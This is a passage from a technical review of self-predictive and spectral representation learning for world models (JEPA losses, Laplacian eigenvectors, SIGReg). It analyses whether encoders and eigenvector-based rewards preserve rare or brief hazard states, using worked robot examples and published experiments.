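which has eigenvalues 1 and −0.8. Train one feature, $z = \alpha u_1 + \beta u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the unit eigenvectors and $\alpha^2 + \beta^2 = 1$. The predictor is the single number $\alpha^2 - 0.8\beta^2$. When $\alpha^2 = 4/9$, it equals zero, so the update is zero as well and training stops at a mixture of the two eigenvectors.

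Tang and colleagues say that a run starting near $u_2$ ends at one of these mixtures. Their own theorem rules this out, because $f$ can't decrease during a run, and it is 0.64 at $u_2$ but 0 at the mixtures. Under their update equation, the run converges to $u_2$, and any small disturbance pushes a run away from the mixtures. In either case, the run doesn't reach the leading eigenvector, $u_1$. About 46% of starting directions lead to $u_2$, which is more useful than $u_1$ here because it distinguishes the two states, while $u_1$ is constant.

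Without symmetry, $f$ can fall during training. In 100 random environments it usually ended well above its starting value, but in one three-state environment it barely moved. In that environment, states 1 and 2 lead to the same places, while the agent reaches states 2 and 3 from the same places. One representation can't group the states in both ways, so Tang and colleagues train a second one that predicts backwards in time. The pair learns singular vectors, with one set for present states and one for next states. On a set of 30 simulated 3D tasks, the two-way method helped about as often as it hurt. It might help with hazards, though. Ordinary eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues merge a dangerous state and a harmless one that lead to the same places, but backward features could separate them if the agent enters them from different places.

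### Temporal-difference features and spectral methods

Many agents learn to predict long-run outcomes instead of the next representation. In *temporal-difference learning*, the target for a prediction is what the agent has just observed plus its own discounted prediction for the next state. *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2023) analyses an encoder that learns to predict discounted future visits to every state, which is the successor representation. Under the paper's assumptions of a uniform state distribution and real eigenvectors, any set of $d$ eigenvectors is a possible stopping point for $d$ features, but only the leading set is stable. This is a step towards proving convergence but does not complete the proof.

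Their order ranks features by the eigenvalue's real part, whereas Tang and colleagues' order uses its absolute value. A feature with eigenvalue $\lambda$ contributes $1 + \gamma\lambda + \gamma^2\lambda^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ to a discounted sum. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this contribution is 10 for the constant, 5.2 for the room feature beside the brief hazard, 1.0 for the brief hazard and 0.53 for the shutter. Temporal-difference learning would therefore drop the shutter first.

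The representation may also never converge. Le Lan and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves through three states in a fixed cycle. In this case, no pair of real features that includes the constant feature is stable, so a two-feature representation keeps rotating as long as training continues.

In a survey of methods that use these decompositions directly, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning*, classify them by the matrix they decompose. The survey's preferred features come from writing the transition probabilities as a product,

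$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \mu(s').$$

If the reward is also a weighted sum of the features $\phi$, then so is the expected discounted reward after each action, under any policy. This is exact only if there are enough features to reproduce all the transition probabilities, which may require infinitely many. Algorithms based on such features matched or beat leading alternatives on more than 20 simulated control tasks, but the benchmark measured reward and did not test whether the features omitted hazardous states.

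These features also describe each action separately, whereas the earlier methods average over the policy's actions. Suppose the robot drives forward on 10% of its steps beside the hatch. Opening the hatch then changes the probability of a fall by 0.1 in the policy's transition matrix, but by 1 in the matrix for driving forward. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same distinction for self-prediction, where a predictor captures the spectra of the separate action matrices if it receives the action and the spectrum of their average if it doesn't.

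| Method | What determines a feature's rank | Place of the shutter (eigenvalue −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Graph Laplacian | Largest eigenvalue | Last |
| Linear self-prediction (Tang and colleagues) | Largest absolute eigenvalue | Among the first |
| Temporal-difference features (Le Lan and colleagues) | Largest real part | Last |
| Factorised transition probabilities (Gao and colleagues) | Largest singular value | Among the first |

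### A JEPA loss as matrix factorisation

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, drop the assumptions of symmetry and equal visits. They fix one action and use a different safeguard against collapse. Let $f(y)$ be the representation of the next state, $g(x)$ the prediction from the present state, and $y'$ a next state drawn independently of $x$. The loss is

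$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x) - f(y)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\big(g(x)^\top f(y')\big)^2.$$

The second term penalises predictions that resemble the representations of unrelated states. It comes from *spectral contrastive learning*, which trains representations by comparing related and unrelated examples.

Let $w(x,y)$ be the probability of the pair, and $w(x)$ and $w(y)$ the separate probabilities of its members. If all representations and predictions have length 1, the first term equals $2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,g(x)^\top f(y)$. Completing the square then turns the whole loss into

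$$\sum_{x,y}\left(\frac{w(x,y)}{\sqrt{w(x)\,w(y)}} - \sqrt{w(x)}\;g(x)^\top f(y)\,\sqrt{w(y)}\right)^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The fraction is an entry of the normalised co-occurrence matrix, which records how often $x$ leads to $y$, scaled by how common the two states are. Training tries to reproduce this matrix as a product of two tables with $k$ features each. By a classical theorem, the best such product keeps the $k$ largest singular values, and the least possible error is the sum of the squares of the others:

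$$\sum_{i>k} \sigma_i^2.$$

In the two-room example, if the data follow the robot's long-run behaviour, the normalised matrix is symmetric and its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. For an encoder with two features, dropping the brief hazard adds only $0.001^2$, or one millionth, to the squared error, while dropping the room feature adds about 0.81. If the hazard is lasting, dropping it would add 0.98, so the best factorisation drops the room feature instead.

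The derivation assumes that the encoder's outputs have unit length, and such an encoder can't always reach this minimum. The best two-feature product for the brief hazard places the hazard halfway between the two rooms, but the midpoint of two different unit-length lists is always shorter than 1. The encoder must therefore put the hazard somewhere else, and the theorem doesn't determine where. The formula thus gives only a lower limit on the error.

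### Hazards that follow a warning

Singular values and eigenvalues can rank the same hazard very differently when events run in one direction. Suppose a warning light comes on with probability 0.001 at each step. On the next step the robot falls, and on the step after that the simulator puts it back. With the states in the order ordinary, warning, fall,

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.999 & 0.001 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

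The constant eigenvector has eigenvalue 1, and the other eigenvalues have an absolute value of about 0.03. In a larger environment, a room feature with eigenvalue 0.9 would rank far above them. But the singular values of the normalised matrix are 1, 1 and 0.001. The second 1 reflects the link from the warning to the fall, which is rare and brief but completely reliable. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier guarantees for JEPAs rely on reversible dynamics, where this gap between singular values and eigenvalues doesn't arise.

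Even at a very low loss, a JEPA may still encode the warning so weakly that it is hard to read from the representation. In the best factorisation, $f$ separates the fall from the other two states, while $g$ separates the warning from the other two. A JEPA has to compute $g$ from $f$, but this $f$ gives the warning and the ordinary state the same representation. Leaving the unit-length condition aside, a flexible predictor could get arbitrarily close to the minimum loss if the encoder made these two representations differ very slightly.

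### How many features to keep

According to the error formula, it is best to use as many features as possible, but Cui and colleagues show that extra features add *sample error*, because the encoder and predictor can fit chance patterns in a limited dataset. The main coefficient in their upper bound on sample error grows roughly with $k^2$, so going from 192 to 384 features would roughly quadruple that coefficient. With too few features, the encoder may discard information about the effects of actions, which they call approximation error. They also use these two errors to bound how far a plan falls short of the best one. Predicting the raw observation is the extreme case, with no approximation error and potentially the most sample error.

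A simulation tested the benefit of leaving information out of the representation, using a point that an agent pushes around a plane. The model received features of the point's position and velocity, further functions of these, and random noise. One version predicted the representation three steps ahead, and the other predicted the full observation. Both did about equally well on short, easy tasks. On tasks that needed about 25 rounds of planning, success fell sharply for the version that predicted observations and much less for the other.

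This supports the claim that self-predictive models drop noise, but the evidence has limits. The "noise level" in the experiment is the noise's weight in the reconstruction loss, so raising it handicaps only the model that reconstructs observations. Cui and colleagues also trained the self-predictive model with a stop-gradient and a variance penalty, not with the loss in their theorem. Finally, the noise was harmless by design, but an equally unpredictable hazard flag would help the encoder predict the future no more than the noise did.

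Another of their experiments suggests that the source of the features can matter more than their number. In a block-pushing task, a planner that used the last layer of a vision network succeeded in 64.0% of trials. Duplicating that layer raised the success rate to 68.0%, while adding an earlier layer raised it to as much as 77.3%. The earlier layers held useful information that the planner couldn't get from the last one.

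### What changes with SIGReg

Cui and colleagues' theorem applies to their own safeguard. When they added its extra term to LeWorldModel, on top of SIGReg, success rates over 150 trials per task rose slightly, from 90.7% to 91.3%, 66.7% to 69.3%, and 84.7% to 85.3%. The term seems harmless, but we can't tell from this whether SIGReg alone leads to the same features.

One part of SIGReg's target does connect to the earlier results. Suppose the features are *whitened*: they have mean zero, unit variance and no correlation with one another. The best linear predictor then leaves an average squared error of

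$$k - \mathrm{Tr}(M^\top M),$$

so minimising the prediction error maximises Tang and colleagues' trace objective. This version needs no stop-gradient, and it weights each state by how often it occurs. The zero mean also excludes the constant eigenvector, which frees one feature for something else.

Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *R2R2*, consider that exclusion a loss because the constant is the leading eigenvector. Their regulariser penalises overlap between features without first subtracting their means. Adding it raised an existing agent's score by about 22% when the agent reused its data heavily. Keeping the constant may help learning, but it can't help distinguish an open hatch from a shut one because it has the same value in every state.

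SIGReg asks for more than whitening, since the whole distribution must be Gaussian. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study a world of independent Gaussian variables, each of which changes according to

$$v' = \rho v + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise. A polynomial feature of degree $d$ has eigenvalue $\rho^d$, so with $\rho = 0.9$ a linear feature has 0.9 and a quadratic one 0.81. Any nonlinear distortion makes a feature less predictable. The best encoder therefore recovers the original variables, up to a rotation. The proof covers any encoder, including a deep network, provided that training reaches the optimum.

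However, the theorem assumes that the encoder has as many features as there are variables and that every variable has the same $\rho$, so the encoder has room for all of them. Suppose two position variables have $\rho = 0.99$ and a swinging load has $\rho = 0.5$. Since $0.99^{68}$ is still above 0.5, 2,414 polynomial features of position alone, up to degree 68, rank above the load. A whitened encoder with 192 features could use all 192 for position and leave out the load. SIGReg makes this less likely, because the square of a Gaussian variable isn't Gaussian and would raise the loss. A hatch that is either open or shut isn't Gaussian either, so Klindt and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover it.

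SIGReg can even favour features that don't help prediction. In its basic form, it specifies the shape of the distribution of the encoder's outputs, but *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026) notes that it makes "no commitment about which directions of variation matter". *Good Views Are Not Enough* (Xu, 2026) constructs worlds with a finite number of scenes, whose details change at random between observations. An encoder that ignores these details produces only a few distinct outputs, which match a bell curve poorly. Encoding some of the details spreads the outputs out and improves the match.

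In Xu's largest example, with 512 features, every whitened encoder that represents only the scene has a loss of about 2.18. An encoder that outputs only the random details has a lower loss, 1.27, even though it predicts worse. Xu proves that every optimal encoder in this example keeps some random detail, but the guaranteed minimum is only 0.015% of the variance.

An unpredictable hazard might stay in the representation for the same reason. In a separate test with four states, Xu made an outcome depend on both the scene and a random detail, and trained a small neural network to predict the outcome from each representation. The network's error was 0.23 higher with whitening alone than with an encoder trained on the outcome itself, but only 0.03 higher with the Gaussian penalty in place of whitening. But the penalty depends only on the distribution of the outputs, so encoding random camera noise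 could satisfy it just as well as encoding a hazard.

### From tables to deep networks

In the table models, every state has its own row, so two states are equally easy to tell apart whether they differ in one pixel or every pixel. These proofs therefore cover how long a hazard lasts and how well the encoder can predict it, but not its size in the image. A deep encoder shares its weights across all images, so learning to detect a small hazard may take many more training steps than learning to detect a change of room. Klindt and colleagues' theorem covers deep encoders at the optimum but doesn't show that training reaches it. LeWorldModel failed to encode the ball in Pong at its default settings, which shows that SIGReg doesn't prevent such losses in practice.

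Real training also takes steps of finite size, and Tang and colleagues found that their features then partly collapsed, although they still captured some of the spectrum. Prediction error is also a poor guide to the result. In You and colleagues' planning experiments, success rates differed by 14 percentage points between training runs, and the one-step prediction error did not explain the difference. A planner considers actions that lead outside the training data, where a low average error on that data does not guarantee accurate predictions.

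Song and colleagues added self-prediction to SimbaV2, an agent that previously had none. As a precaution, they gave its policy and value networks the original state alongside the learned representation, so these networks can use details that the encoder drops.

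## Does it matter how seldom a state is visited?

Tang et al. and Le Lan et al. assume that every state appears equally often in the data, so their results on which eigenvectors training favours can't predict what happens to a state that supplies a thousandth of the data. The lasting hazard in the two-room example isolates the effect of visit frequency. The robot spends only 0.1% of its time there, but the hazard's eigenvalue is 0.99, above the room feature's 0.9, so a method that ranks features by eigenvalue should keep it. If a representation still loses this hazard, the reason can't be that the hazard is too brief.

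### Frequency in the training loss

Most training losses are averages over the data, so each state's error counts in proportion to how often the state appears. Le Lan and colleagues measure the error of a value function as

$$\sum_s \xi(s)\,\big(\phi(s)^\top w - V(s)\big)^2,$$

where $\xi(s)$ is the share of the data that comes from state $s$, $\phi(s)$ is the state's list of features, $w$ is a list of weights and $V(s)$ is the true value. If the hatch has a share of 0.001, an error of 10 there adds as much to the sum as an error of 0.32 in every other state.

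This weighting can also change which features the encoder learns. Suppose the two-room robot also has a harmless charger, which it enters and leaves with the same probabilities as the hatch. An encoder with two features learns to predict, from each state, the discounted number of future visits to every state. Its training targets come from complete recorded runs. Le Lan and colleagues prove that the best features come from multiplying each starting state's row in the table of visit counts by the square root of that state's share, then taking the leading singular vectors of the result.

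For the four states with $\gamma = 0.9$, if all states are weighted equally, the two features separate the hatch from the charger and from the rooms, but both rooms get the same representation. If states are weighted by frequency, the features separate the rooms, but the hatch and the charger get the same representation. Under frequency weighting, dropping the feature that separates the rooms would add about 13.8 to the squared error, while dropping the one that separates the hatch from the charger adds only 0.08. The dynamics are identical in both cases, so the frequency weights alone cause the features to lose the distinction between the hatch and the charger.

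Rescaling the targets reverses this. If we divide each visit count by the square root of the visited state's share, the singular values become $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$, which depends only on the eigenvalue $\lambda$. The two features then separate the hatch from the charger again.

### Why normalised methods can keep rare states

Spectral methods often include such a rescaling. With the lasting hazard, about 47% of all recorded steps stay in room A and 0.1% stay in the hatch. A factorisation of these raw shares would give the hatch almost no weight. But in Cui and colleagues' normalised co-occurrence matrix, the corresponding entries are 0.95 for room A and 0.99 for the hatch.

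The product of two tables approximates this matrix. In each table, the hatch's row is its embedding (its list of features) multiplied by the square root of its share, which is about 0.032. This makes the row small, but dividing it by 0.032 restores the embedding to full size.

Wu and colleagues build the same weighting into their Laplacian features, because their unit-length condition counts each state by its share. Take a feature with mean zero and unit variance that singles out a state with a share of 0.001. At that state it must equal

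$$\sqrt{\frac{0.999}{0.001}} \approx 31.6,$$

and everywhere else it is about −0.03. The room feature is close to 1 in one room and −1 in the other. Along these two features, the squared distance between the rooms is about 4, while the squared distance from a room to the hatch is about 1,000. In the exact solution, then, the rare state stands far apart from the others.

Such extreme values may be hard to learn. Cui and colleagues' factorisation theorem assumes unit-length representations, which rules out a value of 32. Their separate bound on sample error allows larger values, but its main coefficient grows with the cube of the largest value a feature can take. Raising that limit from 1 to 32 multiplies the coefficient by about 33,000. This is only an upper bound, but it suggests a network may need a lot of data to learn such a feature reliably.

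Training in small batches adds noise. A random batch of 256 states has a 77% chance of missing a state with a share of 0.001. In such a batch, the hazard feature's average square is about 0.001 instead of 1, so a variance penalty computed on the batch would treat the feature as nearly collapsed. With one example in the batch, the average square jumps to about 3.9. The encoder gets the right signal only on average over many batches.

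### Hazards that never enter the data

The exact eigenvectors come from the true transition probabilities, but a learning agent has only a sample of transitions, which may not include the hazard.

Suppose the robot starts in a room and records 10,000 steps. It enters the brief hazard about 10 times. That is enough to estimate its eigenvalue roughly, but a two-feature representation drops this hazard anyway. The robot enters the lasting hazard with a probability of only 0.00001 per step. The chance that this hazard appears at all is

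$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

In the other 90.5% of datasets, the estimated transition matrix has two states, so none of its eigenvectors can describe the hatch. Estimated eigenvectors therefore usually miss the lasting hazard, although the exact ones keep it.

When the hazard appears in the sample, it tends to be overrepresented. An average visit lasts 100 steps, which is 1% of the data, or ten times the hazard's true share. The estimated eigenvalue is then about 0.99, so the hazard ranks above the room feature. Two robots with the same method and the same amount of data could end up with different representations because one happened to get stuck. A robot needs about 300,000 steps for a 95% chance of at least one visit.

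The permanent regimes that Ruiz-Morales and colleagues study are an extreme case, since their eigenvalue is 1 however rare they are. But a dataset of 10,000 sequences has only about a 1% chance of including a regime that accounts for one sequence in a million.

### A planning bound for rare starting states

Cui and colleagues measure how far a plan falls short by its *regret*, the probability of reaching the goal under the best plan minus the probability under the plan that the model chooses. For a one-step plan from state $x_0$ to goal $x_g$, their proof bounds the regret by

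$$2\,\sqrt{\frac{\max_a w(x_g \mid a)}{w(x_0)}}\;\sqrt{R},$$

leaving aside a term that cancels on average over goals, by assumption. Here $w(x_0)$ is the share of the data that comes from the starting state, and $w(x_g \mid a)$ is the probability that the goal is the next state after action $a$, averaged over starting states. $R$ is the total squared error of the factorisation, for the action where it is largest.

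The starting state's frequency is in the denominator because of the normalisation. The model approximates normalised entries, but the planner's success depends on the actual transition probabilities. Converting an entry back into a probability multiplies both the entry and its error by $\sqrt{w(x_g \mid a)/w(x_0)}$.

Suppose $R = 0.001$ and the goal is a room with $w(x_g \mid a) = 0.5$ for every action. The bound is about 0.06 if the robot starts in a room that supplies half the data, but about 1.4 if it starts in a hatch that supplies 0.1% of the data. Regret is a difference between two probabilities and can't exceed 1, so the second bound provides no guarantee.

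The one-step theorem averages this factor over starting states. If starting states follow the data's distribution, the hatch adds only $0.001 \times 22.4$, or about 0.02, to the average. The theorem for plans of $T$ steps uses the largest factor among all starting states and multiplies the bound by $T$. The rarest state therefore determines the multi-step bound, even for robots that start elsewhere. The multi-step theorem also assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, but entry to the hatch is random.

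A large upper bound doesn't show that the planner fails. If the model has enough features to reproduce every transition, $R$ and the bound are both zero, however rare the starting state is. The proof also allows for the worst case, in which all of the model's error falls on the one transition that matters. Even then, the planner chooses badly only if the error changes which action looks best.

But a model can have a very low average error and still be completely wrong about where reversing out of the hatch leads. Suppose that reversing out always leads to room A, the model predicts room B, and each room is the next state half the time overall. This mistake adds only 0.004 to $R$, while the same mistake about a room that supplies half the data would add 2. The theorem doesn't establish whether training produces such models.

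### Experiments with rare states and rare rules

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have varied only how often a state appears in a JEPA world model's training data and then tested whether the encoder keeps that state, though several experiments come close.

The study of spectral features closest to this question is *Temporal Abstractions-Augmented Temporally Contrastive Learning*, by Erraqabi, Machado and colleagues (2022). They note that Wu and colleagues restart the agent in uniformly random states, which gives the encoder examples from the whole environment. Erraqabi and colleagues instead returned the agent to one fixed state from time to time, so a random walk seldom reached distant parts of a maze. They found that the Laplacian representation became less expressive, and they call uniform access to states crucial to its quality. They report that training the agent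 to travel into less familiar areas recovers the lost quality. This supports the concern about missing data, but the rare states were whole regions of a maze, far from the start, and none was a hazard.

*World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) varies the frequency of physical rules instead of states. In its benchmark, TailWorld, objects collide, and a rule sets how bouncy they are, how their masses compare, or both. A model watches a demonstration of the current rule and half a second of a new scene before any collision, then predicts the next five seconds. Rare rules always make up 5% of the training samples, while common rules appear 1, 4 or 16 times as often. The expected number of rare examples therefore stays fixed, which separates the effect of being outnumbered from the effect of having too few examples.

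In an example with a rare rule, the predictions of an existing method called MaNGO followed the common rule after the collision, even though the demonstration showed the rare one. Xiao and colleagues propose a method, RIFT, which chooses the rule $e$ with the lowest value of

$$E_e - \tau \log n_e,$$

where $E_e$ measures how poorly the rule explains the demonstration, $n_e$ is its number of training examples, and $\tau$ sets how much frequency matters. With $\tau = 0$, a common rule gets no advantage. RIFT's average position error in the 2D scenes was 0.09 metres, compared with 0.18 for MaNGO, the best of the other methods. RIFT also differs from MaNGO in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the frequency term. The models in this comparison received object positions from a separate, frozen network, so the experiment doesn't test whether an encoder drops rare states from images.

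### Long-tailed image datasets

Studies of still images provide more evidence. A *self-supervised* image encoder learns without labels. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR and MoCo pull together the representations of two altered copies of the same image and push apart those of different images. Wu and colleagues' objective similarly pulls together the representations of consecutive states and pushes apart those of unrelated states. In a *long-tailed* dataset, a few classes supply most of the images. Researchers can isolate the effect of class frequency by comparing a long-tailed dataset with a balanced one of the same size.

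Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, ran this comparison on ImageNet photographs. In one set of runs, the most common class had 250 times as many images as the rarest. They trained a linear probe on the full, nearly balanced ImageNet training set, so that a low score would reflect the encoder rather than a shortage of examples for the probe. With about 116,000 training images, imbalance lowered accuracy from 50.4% to 49.5% for a self-supervised encoder (MoCo v2) and from 54.3% to 52.9% for an encoder trained with labels. With 29,000 images, it lowered accuracy by 0.4 and 3.2 points respectively. The self-supervised encoder lost less accuracy at every dataset size.

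Other comparisons had similar results. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) reports a drop of 0.71 points for MoCo v2, with little difference between rare and common classes. In *Balancing Representations by Identifying and Generating Under-represented Data* (2026), Laitenberger, Kataoka and colleagues gave each class between 5 and 1,280 images. SimCLR's average score on seven tasks differed from its score with balanced data by at most 0.1 points, much less than the variation between training runs.

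An average over classes or tasks can hide a loss in the rare classes, however. Hoang, Lee and Kang (2025), in *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset*, report accuracy separately for common, medium and rare classes. They trained SimCLR on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes), with the most common class 100 times as frequent as the rarest:

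| Dataset and classes | Accuracy after balanced training | Accuracy after long-tailed training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, common | 85.4% | 82.4% |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 86.0% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-10, rare | 82.3% | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-100, common | 49.0% | 51.5% |
| CIFAR-100, medium | 48.7% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-100, rare | 47.6% | 46.0% |

The rare classes lost 12 points on CIFAR-10 but less than 2 on CIFAR-100. So self-supervised learning can tolerate imbalance well, but not always.

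Liu and colleagues think that the encoder learns features from common images that also help it recognise rare ones. To test this, they built a dataset with five common classes of 5,000 images and five rare classes of 10 images. In the common classes, the left half of each image determined the label, and the right half came from a random photograph. In the rare classes, the left half was blank and the right half determined the label. Training with labels did little to make an encoder use the right half of common images, and a probe on that encoder reached 44.3% accuracy on the rare classes. SimCLR, which trains without labels, learned from both halves and reached 70.1%.

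This explanation is only partly reassuring for hazards. The random photographs in the common images included the same kinds of objects that defined the rare classes, so the encoder could learn their appearance from thousands of examples. Liu and colleagues also prove a result for a simplified linear encoder, which keeps the feature that identifies the rare class because that feature is one of the directions in which the common data vary most. An encoder might preserve an open hatch in the same way if the hatch looks like the dark doorways that the robot sees every day, but this mechanism can't help if the hatch's distinguishing feature appears nowhere else.

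### Batches and average scores

Self-supervised encoders can be much more sensitive to the mix of examples within each training batch. *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (Assran, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary ImageNet batches, which contain most of the dataset's 1,000 classes, with batches drawn from only a few classes. Every image had the same overall chance of selection in both cases. With two classes per batch, ImageNet accuracy fell by 17.7 points for both VICReg and MSN, a related method. With eight classes per batch, SimCLR's accuracy fell by 11.2 points. MAE, which reconstructs pixels, lost only 0.1 points, and data2vec, which predicts representations without computing statistics over the batch, lost 0.8.

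Assran and colleagues trace the drop to the terms that prevent collapse by spreading out the representations in a batch. They show that these terms favour features that divide the data into groups of about equal size. A feature that detects a hatch open in 0.1% of images divides the data very unequally. The preference for equal groups seems to conflict with the exact normalised solution, in which a group's size doesn't affect its rank. Noise from small batches may explain part of the difference, but the experiment varied the contents of batches and not the total frequency of any class, so it doesn't settle the matter. A world model might face a similar problem if each batch came from a few recordings in the same room.

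An agent can also do badly in rare situations and still have a high overall score. Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to follow instructions about 50 objects, some of which appeared far more often than others. One agent scored almost perfectly when the test objects appeared as often as they had in training, but it acted correctly less than 60% of the time on the 10 rarest objects. Adding a self-supervised objective helped moderately, but agents that saw all objects equally often still did substantially better. The agents had no separate world model, and we can't tell from their scores whether the encoder failed to distinguish the rare objects or the policy failed to learn what to do with them.

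## Can values built on few eigenvectors register a local penalty?

Mahadevan and Maggioni chose eigenvectors as features so that an agent could build value functions from them. We can test this by giving the agent the exact leading eigenvectors, attaching a large penalty to one state, and checking whether a weighted sum of the eigenvectors can express that penalty. Because the eigenvectors are exact, the test needs no neural network and is not limited by data. Whether the sum can express the penalty depends mainly on how quickly the agent leaves that state.

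### A penalty in one state

A reward function assigns a number to each state, so it is a sum of eigenvectors, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. The smoothest eigenvectors are the low tones. A penalty confined to one state changes abruptly at every edge around it. To measure this, let $\rho(s)$ be the share of time the agent spends in state $s$, and define the frequency of a function $f$ as

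$$F(f) = \frac{\tfrac12\sum_{s,s'} \rho(s)\,P(s,s')\,\big(f(s)-f(s')\big)^2}{\sum_s \rho(s)\,f(s)^2}.$$

The frequency $F$ of an eigenvector of the frequency-weighted Laplacian is its eigenvalue. The frequency of a penalty confined to one state is that state's Cheeger ratio, whatever the size of the penalty. This ratio is 1 for the brief hazard and 0.01 for the lasting one, so a one-state penalty has a high frequency only if the agent soon leaves the state.

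Suppose we rebuild a one-cell penalty from the first $k$ of $N$ eigenvectors. The fraction of the penalty that remains at its own cell varies from cell to cell, but these fractions add up to $k$, so their average is $k/N$. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (Chandrasekar and Machado, 2026) uses a grid of four connected rooms with 104 cells. With 10 eigenvectors, a penalty of −100 in one of those cells would shrink to −9.6 there on average. If the agent visits all cells equally often, the reconstruction still adds up to −100, so the other −90.4 ends up on harmless cells.

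### A bound on the value error

Chandrasekar and Machado prove a bound on how much this matters for values. Let $v^*$ be the optimal value function for the true reward $r$, and $v_k^*$ the optimal value function for its reconstruction from $k$ eigenvectors. Then

$$\max_s |v^*(s) - v_k^*(s)| \;\le\; \frac{\|r\|_G}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{\lambda_{k+1}}},$$

where $\lambda_{k+1}$ is the smallest Laplacian eigenvalue that the representation leaves out. The smoothness term is

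$$\|r\|_G = \Big[\tfrac12\sum_{s,s'} P(s,s')\,\big(r(s)-r(s')\big)^2\Big]^{1/2}.$$

The proof first bounds the error in the reward. Every omitted eigenvector has an eigenvalue of at least $\lambda_{k+1}$, so a reward that varies little between neighbouring states can have only a small component along the omitted eigenvectors. The proof then adds up this error over all future steps, which multiplies it by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$.

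Adding features raises $\lambda_{k+1}$ and tightens the bound, but only so far, because no eigenvalue of this Laplacian exceeds 2. Take a grid in which the agent moves to one of four neighbours at random. A penalty of −100 in an interior cell gives $\|r\|_G = 100$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound stays above 707 until the representation includes every eigenvector. The value error can't exceed 1,000 in any case, so the bound barely limits the error from such a penalty. Chandrasekar and Machado state the theorem for rewards that vary smoothly, and smoother rewards had much smaller value errors in their four-room tests. They note that localised rewards need many eigenvectors, and suggest diffusion wavelets as a more compact alternative. Each of these features covers a limited region at one of several scales.

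### The penalty at the hatch

Suppose the two-room robot now receives a reward of −100 at the hazard and 0 in both rooms. The agent approximates this reward with a weighted sum of its features, using the weights that minimize the average squared error over the data.

For the brief hazard, the features are the constant and the room feature. The room feature contributes nothing, because it equals 0 at the hazard and the rewards in the two rooms are equal. The constant's coefficient is the average reward, $-100 \times 0.000999$. For the lasting hazard, the features are the constant and the hazard feature $(-0.00001, -0.00001, 0.01)$. Multiplying the hazard feature by about −9,990 and subtracting 0.0999 reproduces the reward exactly.

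| State | True reward | Brief hazard, two features | Lasting hazard, two features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 0 | −0.0999 | 0 |
| Room B | 0 | −0.0999 | 0 |
| Hazard | −100 | −0.0999 | −100 |

A reward that is the same everywhere gives the robot no reason to avoid any particular state. A planner using this reward would drive forward into the open hatch if that saved even one step on a delivery. Weighting all three states equally in the fit would raise the penalty to −33.3, but it would still be the same in every state.

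The lasting hazard has the opposite problem. Its two features can't distinguish the rooms, so a reward of +1 for being in room B becomes 0.5 in each room. The robot would avoid the hatch but have no reason to deliver anything.

The theorem compares the optimal values for the true and reconstructed rewards, but it doesn't bound the loss in true value from acting on the reconstructed reward. In the brief-hazard example, suppose that driving forward always takes the robot into the hatch, that other actions never do, and that the robot drove forward on 0.1% of steps during data collection. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the true optimal value is 0 in every state, because the robot can always avoid the hatch. The optimal value for the reconstructed reward is $-0.0999/0.1$, or about −1, so the two differ by only about 1. But all actions tie under the reconstructed reward, so a robot that drives into the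 hatch at every opportunity counts as optimal. Its true value, starting from a room, is about −526.

The proof also assumes that all states are visited equally often, because it treats the eigenvectors as perpendicular without weighting states by their share of the data. For the brief hazard, the proof's formula gives an upper bound of about 71 on the largest reward error, but the actual error is 99.9. Weighting states by visit frequency gives a correct bound of about 3.2 on the average error. Dividing this by the square root of the hazard's share of the data gives a bound of about 100 on the error at the hazard itself.

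### Switching between behaviours

Chandrasekar and Machado's main proposal is a way to overcome the limits of a fixed weighted sum. Before it has a task, the agent learns $k$ eigenvectors from reward-free data. It also trains one network that takes a list of weights $w$ and produces a policy for the reward $w^\top \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is the list of features. The simplest way to handle a new task is to fit $w$ to some examples of the reward and follow the resulting policy throughout. This is called *zero-shot* control because the agent does no further training.

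The Laplacian Keyboard instead adds a second policy that picks a new $w$ every few steps, based on the current state. A sequence of these choices can produce behaviour that no single $w$ produces. In one four-room example, the zero-shot policy built on five eigenvectors never reached the goal, but three six-step behaviours run in sequence followed a nearly optimal route.

The larger tests used four movement tasks for each of three simulated bodies. With a single eigenvector, the upper policy can only choose to increase or decrease one feature, yet switching between the two more than doubled the zero-shot score on several tasks. With 10 eigenvectors, the average gain was 447% for a two-legged walker, 15% for a running cheetah and 3% for a four-legged robot. The four-legged robot had little to gain because its leading eigenvector already tracked the height of its torso, which mattered in all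 four tasks.

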